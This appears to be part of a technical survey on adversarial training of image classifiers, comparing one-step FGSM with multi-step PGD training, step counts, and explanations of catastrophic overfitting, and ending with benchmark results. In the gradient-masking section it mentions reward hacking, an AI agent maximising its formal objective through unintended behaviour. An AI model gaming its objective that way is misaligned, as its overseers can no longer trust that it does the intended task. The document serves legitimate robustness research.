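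| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Changing the training attack from FGSM to PGD raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by 3 percentage points. FGSM training made the networks less robust to PGD than ordinary training did. Their loss on FGSM examples fell almost to zero, but the worst loss in the box, which the min-max problem aims to minimize, stayed high.

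In the PGD rows, widening the network cut its training loss from 1.11 to 0.0218 but raised accuracy under PGD on test images by only 2.1 points. The wide network fitted nearly all its attacked training images but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Training against a stronger attack therefore had little left to correct, unless PGD was missing much higher losses on the training images, which the restart experiment makes unlikely. The remaining test errors came mostly from poor generalisation.

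### Why multi-step training later worked on ImageNet

Mądry and colleagues noted that their results contradicted the ImageNet experiment, but they did not test the method on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow were the first to try PGD training at that scale, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They used Inception v3 again, kept the mixture of clean and attacked images in each batch, and trained for about six days on more than fifty GPUs. They thought the 2016 attempt had failed because BIM lacks PGD's random start.

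The random start helped very little. At limits of up to 16, the network's accuracy under the most damaging attack they tried was 3.9%, compared with the 0.7% they list for ordinary training and 1.5% for the earlier one-step training (both also in the last row of the ImageNet table above). They got 27.9% by adding a penalty that keeps the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image close together, but other researchers soon disputed that result.

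The first convincing success came from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). Its baseline was ResNet-152, a much deeper network than Inception v3, trained on PGD with thirty steps of size 1 at a limit of 16. The attack started at the clean image in a fifth of the batches and at a random point in the rest. Unlike in the two earlier attempts, the network trained only on attacked images. Training took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. The network scored 52.5% under PGD-10 and 39.2% under PGD-2000.

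Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured the effect of that last difference. Keeping the network and training attack the same, they added the clean version of every image to the batch and weighted clean and attacked images equally. Accuracy under PGD-2000 fell from 39.2% to 20.9%. The networks trained on mixtures also kept losing accuracy as the test attack took more steps, while the accuracy of the network trained only on attacked images levelled off.

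Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance across the batch. Clean and attacked images had quite different means and variances, so one set of statistics suited neither. When they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights, accuracy under PGD-2000 recovered to 38.3%, even with clean images in training. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixing clean and attacked images in every batch because they found this important to make batch normalisation work.

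Mixed batches are only part of the explanation. ResNet-152 trained with them still reached 20.9%, far more than the 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues got from Inception v3, and the two experiments differed in many training settings as well as in the network. The original guess about size also has some support, because Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy kept improving as they added layers, up to 638, although extra depth improves ordinary accuracy very little at that scale.

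No experiment in this series repeated the 2016 setup with only one change, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed. But the 2016 failure is no longer evidence against training on multi-step attacks, because the same kind of attack worked well in another setup, and changing the composition of the batch moved robust accuracy by 18.3 points with the attack unchanged. The test attacks in these later ImageNet experiments aimed at a chosen wrong class. An attack that accepts any error, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would probably lower all the figures.

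### Two large steps against seven small ones

Comparing FGSM with PGD doesn't show how strong a training attack needs to be, because the two differ so much in strength. Wang and Zhang made a finer comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained one network with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of size 2, and another with two steps of size 8. Both attacks started at a random point within a limit of 8. Two steps of size 8 can move a pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other, but the attack computes the gradient only twice. Including the weight update, training takes three gradient computations per batch instead of eight.

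| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 2 steps of 8 | PGD, 7 steps of 2 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| 2 steps of 8 | 88.2% | 56.9% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 46.7% | 46.2% |

The two networks were almost equally robust. Wang and Zhang concluded that a stronger training attack does not necessarily give a more robust network, and suggested that small gradients with respect to the image might be what matters. The table also supports a less surprising explanation. The two attacks are almost equally strong, so training with either should give nearly the same result. The first network's accuracy was 53.0% under the two-step attack and 51.2% under the seven-step attack. On the second network, the accuracies differed by 2.7 points.

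The seven-step network is slightly more accurate under attack, and its advantage grows with the length of the test attack, from 0.1 points under FGSM to 1.0 under PGD-100. Even the 1.0-point difference could be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 47% has a standard error of about half a point. This doesn't include differences between training runs, which can be larger than the effect. With the same settings and the same 20-step test attack, Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8%, 1.8 points less than Wang and Zhang's figure.

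### Varying the number of steps

Later studies tested step counts between one and twenty. Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8. They kept the step size at 2 and changed only the number of steps.

| Training steps | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 43.3% |
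| 5 | 83.6% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| 15 | 82.9% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 48.3% |

Going from one step to five doubled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 points. Going from five to twenty raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Robey, Chamon and colleagues also varied the number of steps in their own method, which adds random noise to each attack step and uses a different loss. Its robust accuracy levelled off slightly earlier, reaching 50.2% with three steps, 50.7% with five and 51.4% with twenty.

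The rise over the first few steps has two causes. With a step size of 2, an attack needs at least four steps to move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the box, and at least eight to move it from one edge to the other. The shorter attacks therefore searched less thoroughly, but they may also have produced smaller perturbations, as if the limit had been lower, which would explain the high clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network in the same paper, whose single training step covered the whole limit, had a clean accuracy of 72.6% and scored 40.7% under PGD-20. Its robust accuracy was 17 points higher and its clean accuracy 20 points lower than those of the network trained with a single step of 2, although both attacks used one gradient step.

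It is also 40.7 points more than Mądry and colleagues got from FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The two papers used different networks and training schedules, and Robey, Chamon and colleagues chose their settings by robust accuracy on held-out images, which could have helped them avoid a collapsed network. One-step training at a limit of 8 can give very different results, while PGD training gave similar results in both papers.

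Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, adjusted the step size to the number of steps. They used a larger network, trained it with and without additional unlabelled images, and measured robust accuracy with stronger attacks, including Auto-PGD. The third column below is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, which is the furthest a pixel can move.

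| Training steps | Step size | Furthest travel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

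The second step gave by far the largest gain, adding 14.3 points of robust accuracy and 17.5 points of clean accuracy. In this range, a stronger attack improved both measures. Gowal and colleagues conclude that stronger training attacks give more robust networks, with diminishing returns.

Their figures also suggest that the number of steps does not explain all of the gain. Going from two steps to four, while the furthest a pixel could travel stayed at 10, added only 0.16 points without the extra images and 1.56 points with them. Going from four to eight added 2.14 and 2.44 points, but the furthest travel also rose to 14. From a random start near one edge of the box, a pixel needs to move almost 16 to reach the other edge, so some of the gain that the paper attributes to more steps may come from longer travel. Longer travel would also explain why two steps of 8 did so well in Wang and Zhang's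 experiment.

Two other papers report much larger gains between five and ten steps. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), which also used a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, doubling the number of PGD steps had these effects:

| Network | Clean, 5 steps | Clean, 10 steps | Under PGD-10, 5 steps | Under PGD-10, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 84.41% | 79.41% | 29.32% | 38.15% |
| Wide ResNet | 89.83% | 80.53% | 37.86% | 48.33% |
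| Plain convolutional network | 86.85% | 82.10% | 26.00% | 41.35% |

*TAET* (2025) studied adversarial training on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. Increasing the training attack from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. Robust accuracy peaked at 30 steps, but each pass over the training data took 208 seconds, compared with 85 seconds at ten steps. The paper recommends ten steps as a compromise.

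These gains of 9 to 15 points are hard to reconcile with the 0.2 points that Robey, Chamon and colleagues found over the same range, unless the five-step attacks were too weak for some reason other than the number of steps. Steps too small to cross the box would produce this pattern of high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy after five steps. *Rethinking PGD Attack* also supports this explanation with results for its proposed attack, which follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. Training the ResNet on five steps of that attack gave a robust accuracy of 44.67%, compared with 29.32% for five steps of PGD and 38.15% for ten. So five gradient computations were enough to train a fairly robust network, but five-step PGD used them inefficiently.

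For CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, adding steps to the training attack brings little further gain after about five to ten, provided the steps are large enough to cross the box. Beyond ten steps, Robey, Chamon and colleagues gained 0.2 points by doubling the number, and Gowal and colleagues gained about 0.5 by going to sixteen. Neither found that extra steps reduced robust accuracy by more than a tenth of a point, but training on twenty steps takes nearly twice as many gradient computations as training on ten. The gains can level off at a different number of steps on other data, as in the long-tailed experiment.

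### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of strength

These experiments use the number of steps as a proxy for the strength of the attack. None of the step-count studies measured how close the training attack came to the highest loss in the box during training. An attack can be adequate for most of training but fail briefly, and a reader could not use final accuracies alone to distinguish it from an attack that was slightly too weak throughout.

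Which training attack looks better can also depend on the perturbation limit used in the test, so a comparison at a single limit can mislead. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared training with one PGD step and with seven, using a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under PGD-20 with ten restarts, the one-step networks were more accurate at small test limits and the seven-step networks at large ones. This would be expected if the weaker attack trades robustness for clean accuracy, because a test at a very small limit is almost a test of clean accuracy.

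When training stops can matter more than whether the training attack uses seven steps or ten. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell 8.2 points to 48.6% by the end of the same run, with the same training attack. If an attack with more steps makes a network peak earlier or decline faster, comparing the final networks mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of training too long.

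Other parts of the training recipe have effects of similar or larger size. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, increasing the training attack from eight steps to sixteen raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points. Testing a running average of the weights from training, instead of the final weights, raised it by up to 1.5 points, and using a deeper and wider network raised it by 2.4. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it by 5.1 points, and a different learning-rate schedule lowered it by 3.3. They had tuned these settings for ten-step training, so separate tuning may improve the results for other numbers of steps. Repeated runs at ten steps varied by about 0.2 points in robust accuracy and 1.2 in clean accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy from ten steps to sixteen is therefore plausible, but the accompanying rise in clean accuracy, from 84.85% to 85.90%, is within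 that variation.

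## How training against a one-step attack collapses

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and found it had no robustness to PGD, while Robey, Chamon and colleagues reached 40.7% accuracy against PGD with the same training attack. The likely reason for the difference is that one-step training can work for many passes over the data and then fail abruptly. Researchers noticed the symptoms in finished networks several years before anyone studied the failure itself closely.

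### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on standard FGSM examples, the network became more accurate on attacked ImageNet images than on clean ones. Its clean accuracy was 76.6%, but it scored 86.2% under FGSM at a perturbation limit of 2 and 88.7% at a limit of 8.

They named the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassified it when the attack did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that ignore the true label, such as the least-likely-class variant. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images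 in the original FGSM-trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, too few to notice among the many errors the attack caused.

A network can do better on attacked images than on clean ones without recognising the label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect with an attack that did not use the true labels, and argues that it can arise in any network trained on one-step examples. In the one-pixel example, it arose because FGSM stepped past the peak in the loss and landed where the loss was lower than at the clean image.

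### Gradient masking in one-step-trained networks

One-step training can reward a network for making the attack miss damaging perturbations. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the loss on one-step examples has at least two very different minima. The network may resist every perturbation in the box, or damaging perturbations may remain that the attack no longer finds. In the second case, the gap between attacked loss and worst loss is extreme. The paper compares this case to reward hacking, in which an AI agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

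"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested for this collapse in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients' average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions.

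The adversarially trained network made more errors when the perturbations were computed on other networks than when they were computed on itself. At a perturbation limit of 16, its error rate was 26.6% under its own one-step perturbations and between 35.2% and 36.3% under those copied from four other networks. The ordinary Inception v3 showed the opposite pattern, with an error rate of 69.6% under its own perturbations and at most 43.8% under copied ones.

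Adversarial training had weakened the attack itself. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to recognise its own perturbations, they should still have worked well on the undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a small random step before the gradient step made the one-step attack much stronger, because the random step moved the input out of the region around the clean image where the loss curves sharply. They proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations, but the method mainly protects against attacks computed on other networks.

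### Random starts and longer steps

Wong and colleagues included a random step in the training attack and found that robustness depended on how it was done. Tramèr and colleagues had moved every pixel by half the limit in a random direction, then taken a gradient step of the same size. In ten MNIST runs with this method, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs failed completely while others did fairly well. Starting from a random point anywhere within the limit and taking a full gradient step gave an average of 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

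For CIFAR-10, they trained PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, at a limit of 8. The last column gives accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts and a step size of 2.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
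| Random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Robust accuracy increased with the step size up to 10 but collapsed for steps longer than 11. The step of 16, which always reaches the edge of the allowed perturbation box, gave the highest clean accuracy in the table but no robustness, so larger training perturbations do not by themselves make a network more robust.

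Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of passes over the data. It also drops on the training images, so this is not the usual failure to generalise to new images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack. The paper also reports it when training on a single step of DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

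One-step training can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one on FGSM with a random start and one on PGD, and computed their robustness exactly by mathematical optimisation instead of estimating it with an attack. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained network on 96.7%.

The random start prevents collapse only when the limit is small enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at every limit from 1 to 16, with five runs each. Plain FGSM training worked up to a limit of 6. Adding a random start, with a step of 1.25 times the limit, extended this to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was 0%.

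### The collapse, batch by batch

In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM training runs at a limit of 8, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM for the first 22 passes over the data, so FGSM was nearly as effective as the much longer PGD attack. Around pass 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training with ResNet-18 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two were no longer related. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches.

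The cosine gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sign that takes almost no extra computation. The method compares the gradient used to make each perturbation with the gradient at the attacked image. The weight update can also compute the second gradient if backpropagation is extended to the pixels. In the paper's FGSM run, the two gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

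A short PGD attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2 rose to 86% after accuracy under PGD-10 had already collapsed. Anyone monitoring training with PGD-3 would have thought robustness was improving.

Of the images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. On the clean versions of these images, the network had given the true class a smaller lead over the runner-up, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. In a second training run, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

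### Do the weights drift?

Pan also used weight averaging, updating the average after each batch as

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

where w is the current weights. A network with the averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. To see what separated it from the collapsed network, Pan tested points on the straight line between them:

w(a) = w̄ + a(w − w̄), for a from 0 to 1

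After the collapse, moving along this line removed 69% to 77% of the PGD-10 accuracy, and the accuracy curve bent sharply when a was between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss on one-step training examples stayed within 7.5% of its level and was no lower at the collapsed end.

Pan concludes that the training loss is almost flat in the direction the weights move during the collapse. Gradient descent therefore does little to correct this movement, and noise from the random choice of batches can push the weights out of the robust region. Averaging the weights over training steps cancels much of that noise, so the averaged weights stay in that region.

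The weight average stayed robust during the collapse, but that is weak evidence for this. 100 batches replace only about 5% of the average, so it would have stayed robust for a while whatever moved the weights. Another 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs give better evidence, because the average collapsed 6 to 24 passes later in four of them and did not collapse in the other seven.

The flat training loss is harder to reconcile with the earlier run in which FGSM accuracy doubled, since such a jump should considerably lower the loss on FGSM examples. Pan trained with label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes and keeps the loss well above zero even for an ideal network. If the measured loss included label smoothing, relative changes would look smaller.

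Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Accuracy never dropped more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it dropped at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal pass of every observed collapse. Pan applied the reset to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

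The timing of the first reset was critical. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed that reset by one pass. By then the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the network never recovered. Resetting the same run after a fixed number of passes, with no monitoring, worked nearly as well as the 8-point threshold, so the recovery came from the averaged weights and monitoring only determined when to reset.

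Resets did not stop plain FGSM training from collapsing, even though this was the method in which Pan had measured the drift. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in how the weights move, which also shifts their average. But a persistent bias means that something pushes the weights towards collapse, so random drift alone cannot explain the failure.

### Variety, curvature, size or a trigger

FGSM started from the clean image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that these training perturbations were too uniform, so the network became robust only at those values. Consistent with this, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the pixel changes were between 0 and ε in size than when they attacked a network that had not collapsed.

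Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 during training and then moving every pixel to the nearer edge of the box, so that the network trained only on perturbations of −8 and 8. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM training at the same limit. Training only on corner perturbations is therefore safe if the attack finds a damaging corner.

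They blame curvature instead. FGSM is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere in the box, so they measured how much it changes:

gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

where η is a random point in the box. A loss that is a straight line across the box has an alignment of 1, and unrelated gradients give a value near 0. In the run that collapsed around pass 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. It had started at 0.85 with random initial weights, which explains why FGSM works early in training. For a very wide single-layer network with random weights, they proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at the start.

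A network with one convolutional layer of four filters shows how alignment can disappear. Trained at a limit of 10, it collapsed in the same way as the deep networks. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On clean images, most of the ReLU units behind it were off, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. A unit contributes to the gradient only when it is on, so the gradients at the clean and noisy images had little in common. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

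In deep networks, no single filter was found to be responsible for the collapse. Pan's measurements also suggest that the change is spread across the network, because restoring the parts whose weights had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

To test whether curvature causes the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to the training loss that grows as alignment falls. The method, GradAlign, prevented collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at every limit up to 16, and in further tests at 24 and 32. It roughly triples the training time because it differentiates through a gradient. The experiment shows that keeping the loss nearly straight is enough to prevent collapse in one-step training, but it does not show what makes the loss curved.

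Large gradients may contribute to the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient norm and trained on each group separately. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the groups with the largest gradients.

Teymourian and colleagues describe the curvature in more detail and link it to training at a single perturbation size. They took a collapsed network that had been trained at a limit of 8 and moved test images different distances along the FGSM direction. Accuracy dropped sharply at a distance of 2 but was high at 6. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2 and dropped at 6. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network fits the points it was trained on but has high loss between them.

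Their method, SORA, therefore draws a different step size for every pixel at random, between 0 and a maximum that adapts to the curvature:

maximum step = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed cap

Here α₀ is a constant, and v is a running average of p · g′ / ‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient at the starting point, p is its sign and g′ is the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and the ratio is 1, so the steps are as long as the cap allows. If the slope shrinks or reverses, v drops and the steps get shorter. SORA avoided collapse in the paper's tests on several datasets and networks.

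However, fixed size alone cannot explain the collapse, because PGD training restricted to corners changed every pixel by exactly 8 and did not collapse. Teymourian and colleagues claim only that fixed sizes and directions make the collapse worse, which is consistent with both results.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images so that the network later responds to the trigger. They argue that the network learns one pathway for ordinary image features and a separate one for patterns in the FGSM perturbations that reveal the class. This extends the idea of label leaking to explain the collapse.

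The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with random starts and a perturbation limit of 16. Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. Afterwards, the groups overlapped completely, which the researchers take as a sign that a new pathway dominates the gradients. The overlap seems to conflict with the idea that perturbations reveal the class, but they answer that the trigger is a weak component shared by images of the same class, and that the main pattern can hide it.

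To test this, they added a training term that rewards perturbations for differing from the average perturbation of their class. Without it, the final network scored 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10. With it, the scores were 44.15% and 33.99%, and training did not collapse. The term may have helped by removing a possible trigger of the collapse, but it could also have made the perturbations less predictable or the loss less curved. Fine-tuning the collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the network soon collapsed again.

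Methods based on each of these explanations can prevent the collapse, so their success does not show which explanation is right. The loss of local linearity has the most direct support, because it is the exact condition under which FGSM fails, it appears just before robust accuracy drops, and preventing it keeps training stable. The other explanations are better seen as ways this nonlinearity might arise or be used. Experiments contradict only the strong form of the variety explanation, that training must include perturbations inside the box.

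### Why random starts help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps simply by making the perturbation shorter. With the limit ε and step size α, they calculated its root-mean-square change per pixel:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start, a limit of 8 and a step of 10, the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel is about 7.1, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss, which is usually more accurate over a shorter distance. Training with FGSM from the clean image, with a step of 7 and no randomness, gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Both results used early stopping.

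de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a method that this explanation does not cover. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the limit to each image, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full step, without clipping the result back into the box. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the root-mean-square change at a limit of 8 is about 12.2. N-FGSM nevertheless avoided collapse at the limits they tested, with more noise or shorter steps in a few difficult cases.

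The table compares perturbation sizes with results from all three groups. Each group used PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it against PGD-50 with ten restarts, at a perturbation limit of 8.

| Training attack | Root-mean-square pixel change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| FGSM, step 7, stopped early | 7.0 | 45.35% |
| Random start, step 10, clipped | 7.1 | 46.06% |
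| Random start, step 16, clipped | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| PGD-10, moved to corners | 8.0 | 50.64% |
| Noise up to 8, step 10, not clipped | 11.0 | 49.68% |
| Noise up to 8, step 12, not clipped | 12.9 | 0% |

Whether training collapses seems to depend on the amount of noise relative to the gradient step. In the last two rows, the same noise was enough to prevent collapse with a step of 10 but not with one of 12. Total length doesn't separate the successes from the failures, and neither does the gradient step alone, since N-FGSM and plain FGSM both take a gradient step of 8. When de Jorge and colleagues used longer steps without noise, training still collapsed.

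Clipping makes large amounts of noise less useful. Suppose the limit is 8, the noise shifts a pixel by 12, and the gradient step increases the shift to 20. Clipping reduces the shift to 8, but it would have done the same to the noise alone, so the gradient step has no effect. Without clipping, the network trains on both the noise and the full gradient step.

Noise probably helps by changing the network as well as the attack. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM training produces a smooth loss surface, as GradAlign does. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to training images made the loss closer to linear, while three other common ways of altering the images did not. This would explain how N-FGSM can use larger perturbations than FGSM and still have useful gradients.

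Random starts can also help a network recover. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested networks every ten batches and found that even a successful run suddenly lost robustness, then regained it within a few batches. Testing once per pass had missed this. They suggest that random starts sometimes let FGSM find a useful direction again after the collapse has begun. But all 25 of their random-start runs, each planned for 100 passes, collapsed before pass 70.

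They then trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever held-out robust accuracy dropped. The network remained robust despite several collapses. Adding random starts made collapses much rarer, so they seem to prevent some collapses as well as help with recovery. The quick recovery also fits Pan's finding that robust and collapsed weights lie close together with no barrier between them. It suggests that training needs only a useful attack direction to recover.

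Even so, random starts do not help in every run. On ImageNet at a limit of 6, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a random start collapsed after three passes, while plain FGSM training did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse. Their models reached 16.49% robust accuracy with a random start and 0.08% without one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so their result could be due to chance.

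### Multi-step training can collapse too

Training with two gradient steps (PGD-2) can also collapse at large perturbation limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this when each step was half the limit, as did de Jorge and colleagues. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that PGD-2 training at a limit of 16 sometimes ended with poor robustness. The method of Shafahi and colleagues, which updates the image and the weights together, collapsed at large limits as well.

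This fits the curvature account. At a limit of 16, each PGD-2 step has length 8, the same as the single FGSM step at a limit of 8, where plain FGSM training collapses. Recomputing the gradient halfway helps, but each step still relies on a straight-line approximation over a long distance. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 training prevented the collapse and improved robustness at a limit of 16. With short enough steps, a network would have to mislead the attack repeatedly, which is presumably harder than misleading it once.

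Training against multi-step attacks has been much more reliable in these experiments. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 comparison, PGD-10 training did not collapse at any limit up to 16. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) compared FGSM and PGD-7 training for 200 passes at a limit of 8, and only FGSM training collapsed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that N-FGSM, which still uses one gradient step, also collapses when the perturbation limit is large enough.

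## Benchmarks of one-step against multi-step training

Several methods keep one-step training from collapsing, but the resulting network may still be less robust than one trained with PGD. The difference is hard to judge from published scores because research groups use different networks, training lengths and data. Pan and Yao point out that the leading entries on the RobustBench leaderboard also vary, from residual networks to vision transformers, and increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. A high rank may come from the network or the data, so it is weak evidence about the training attack. Pan and Yao also warn that using this many generated images may make training and test data less distinct and inflate the scores.

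### One recipe for more than twenty methods

Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented more than twenty training methods in a single codebase, the FastAT Benchmark, and ran them all under the same settings. Every CIFAR network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with no extra images. After each epoch, the code runs PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, and it keeps the checkpoint that does best on this test. Each score is an average over three runs. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

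| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50 | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 49 min |
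| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 min |

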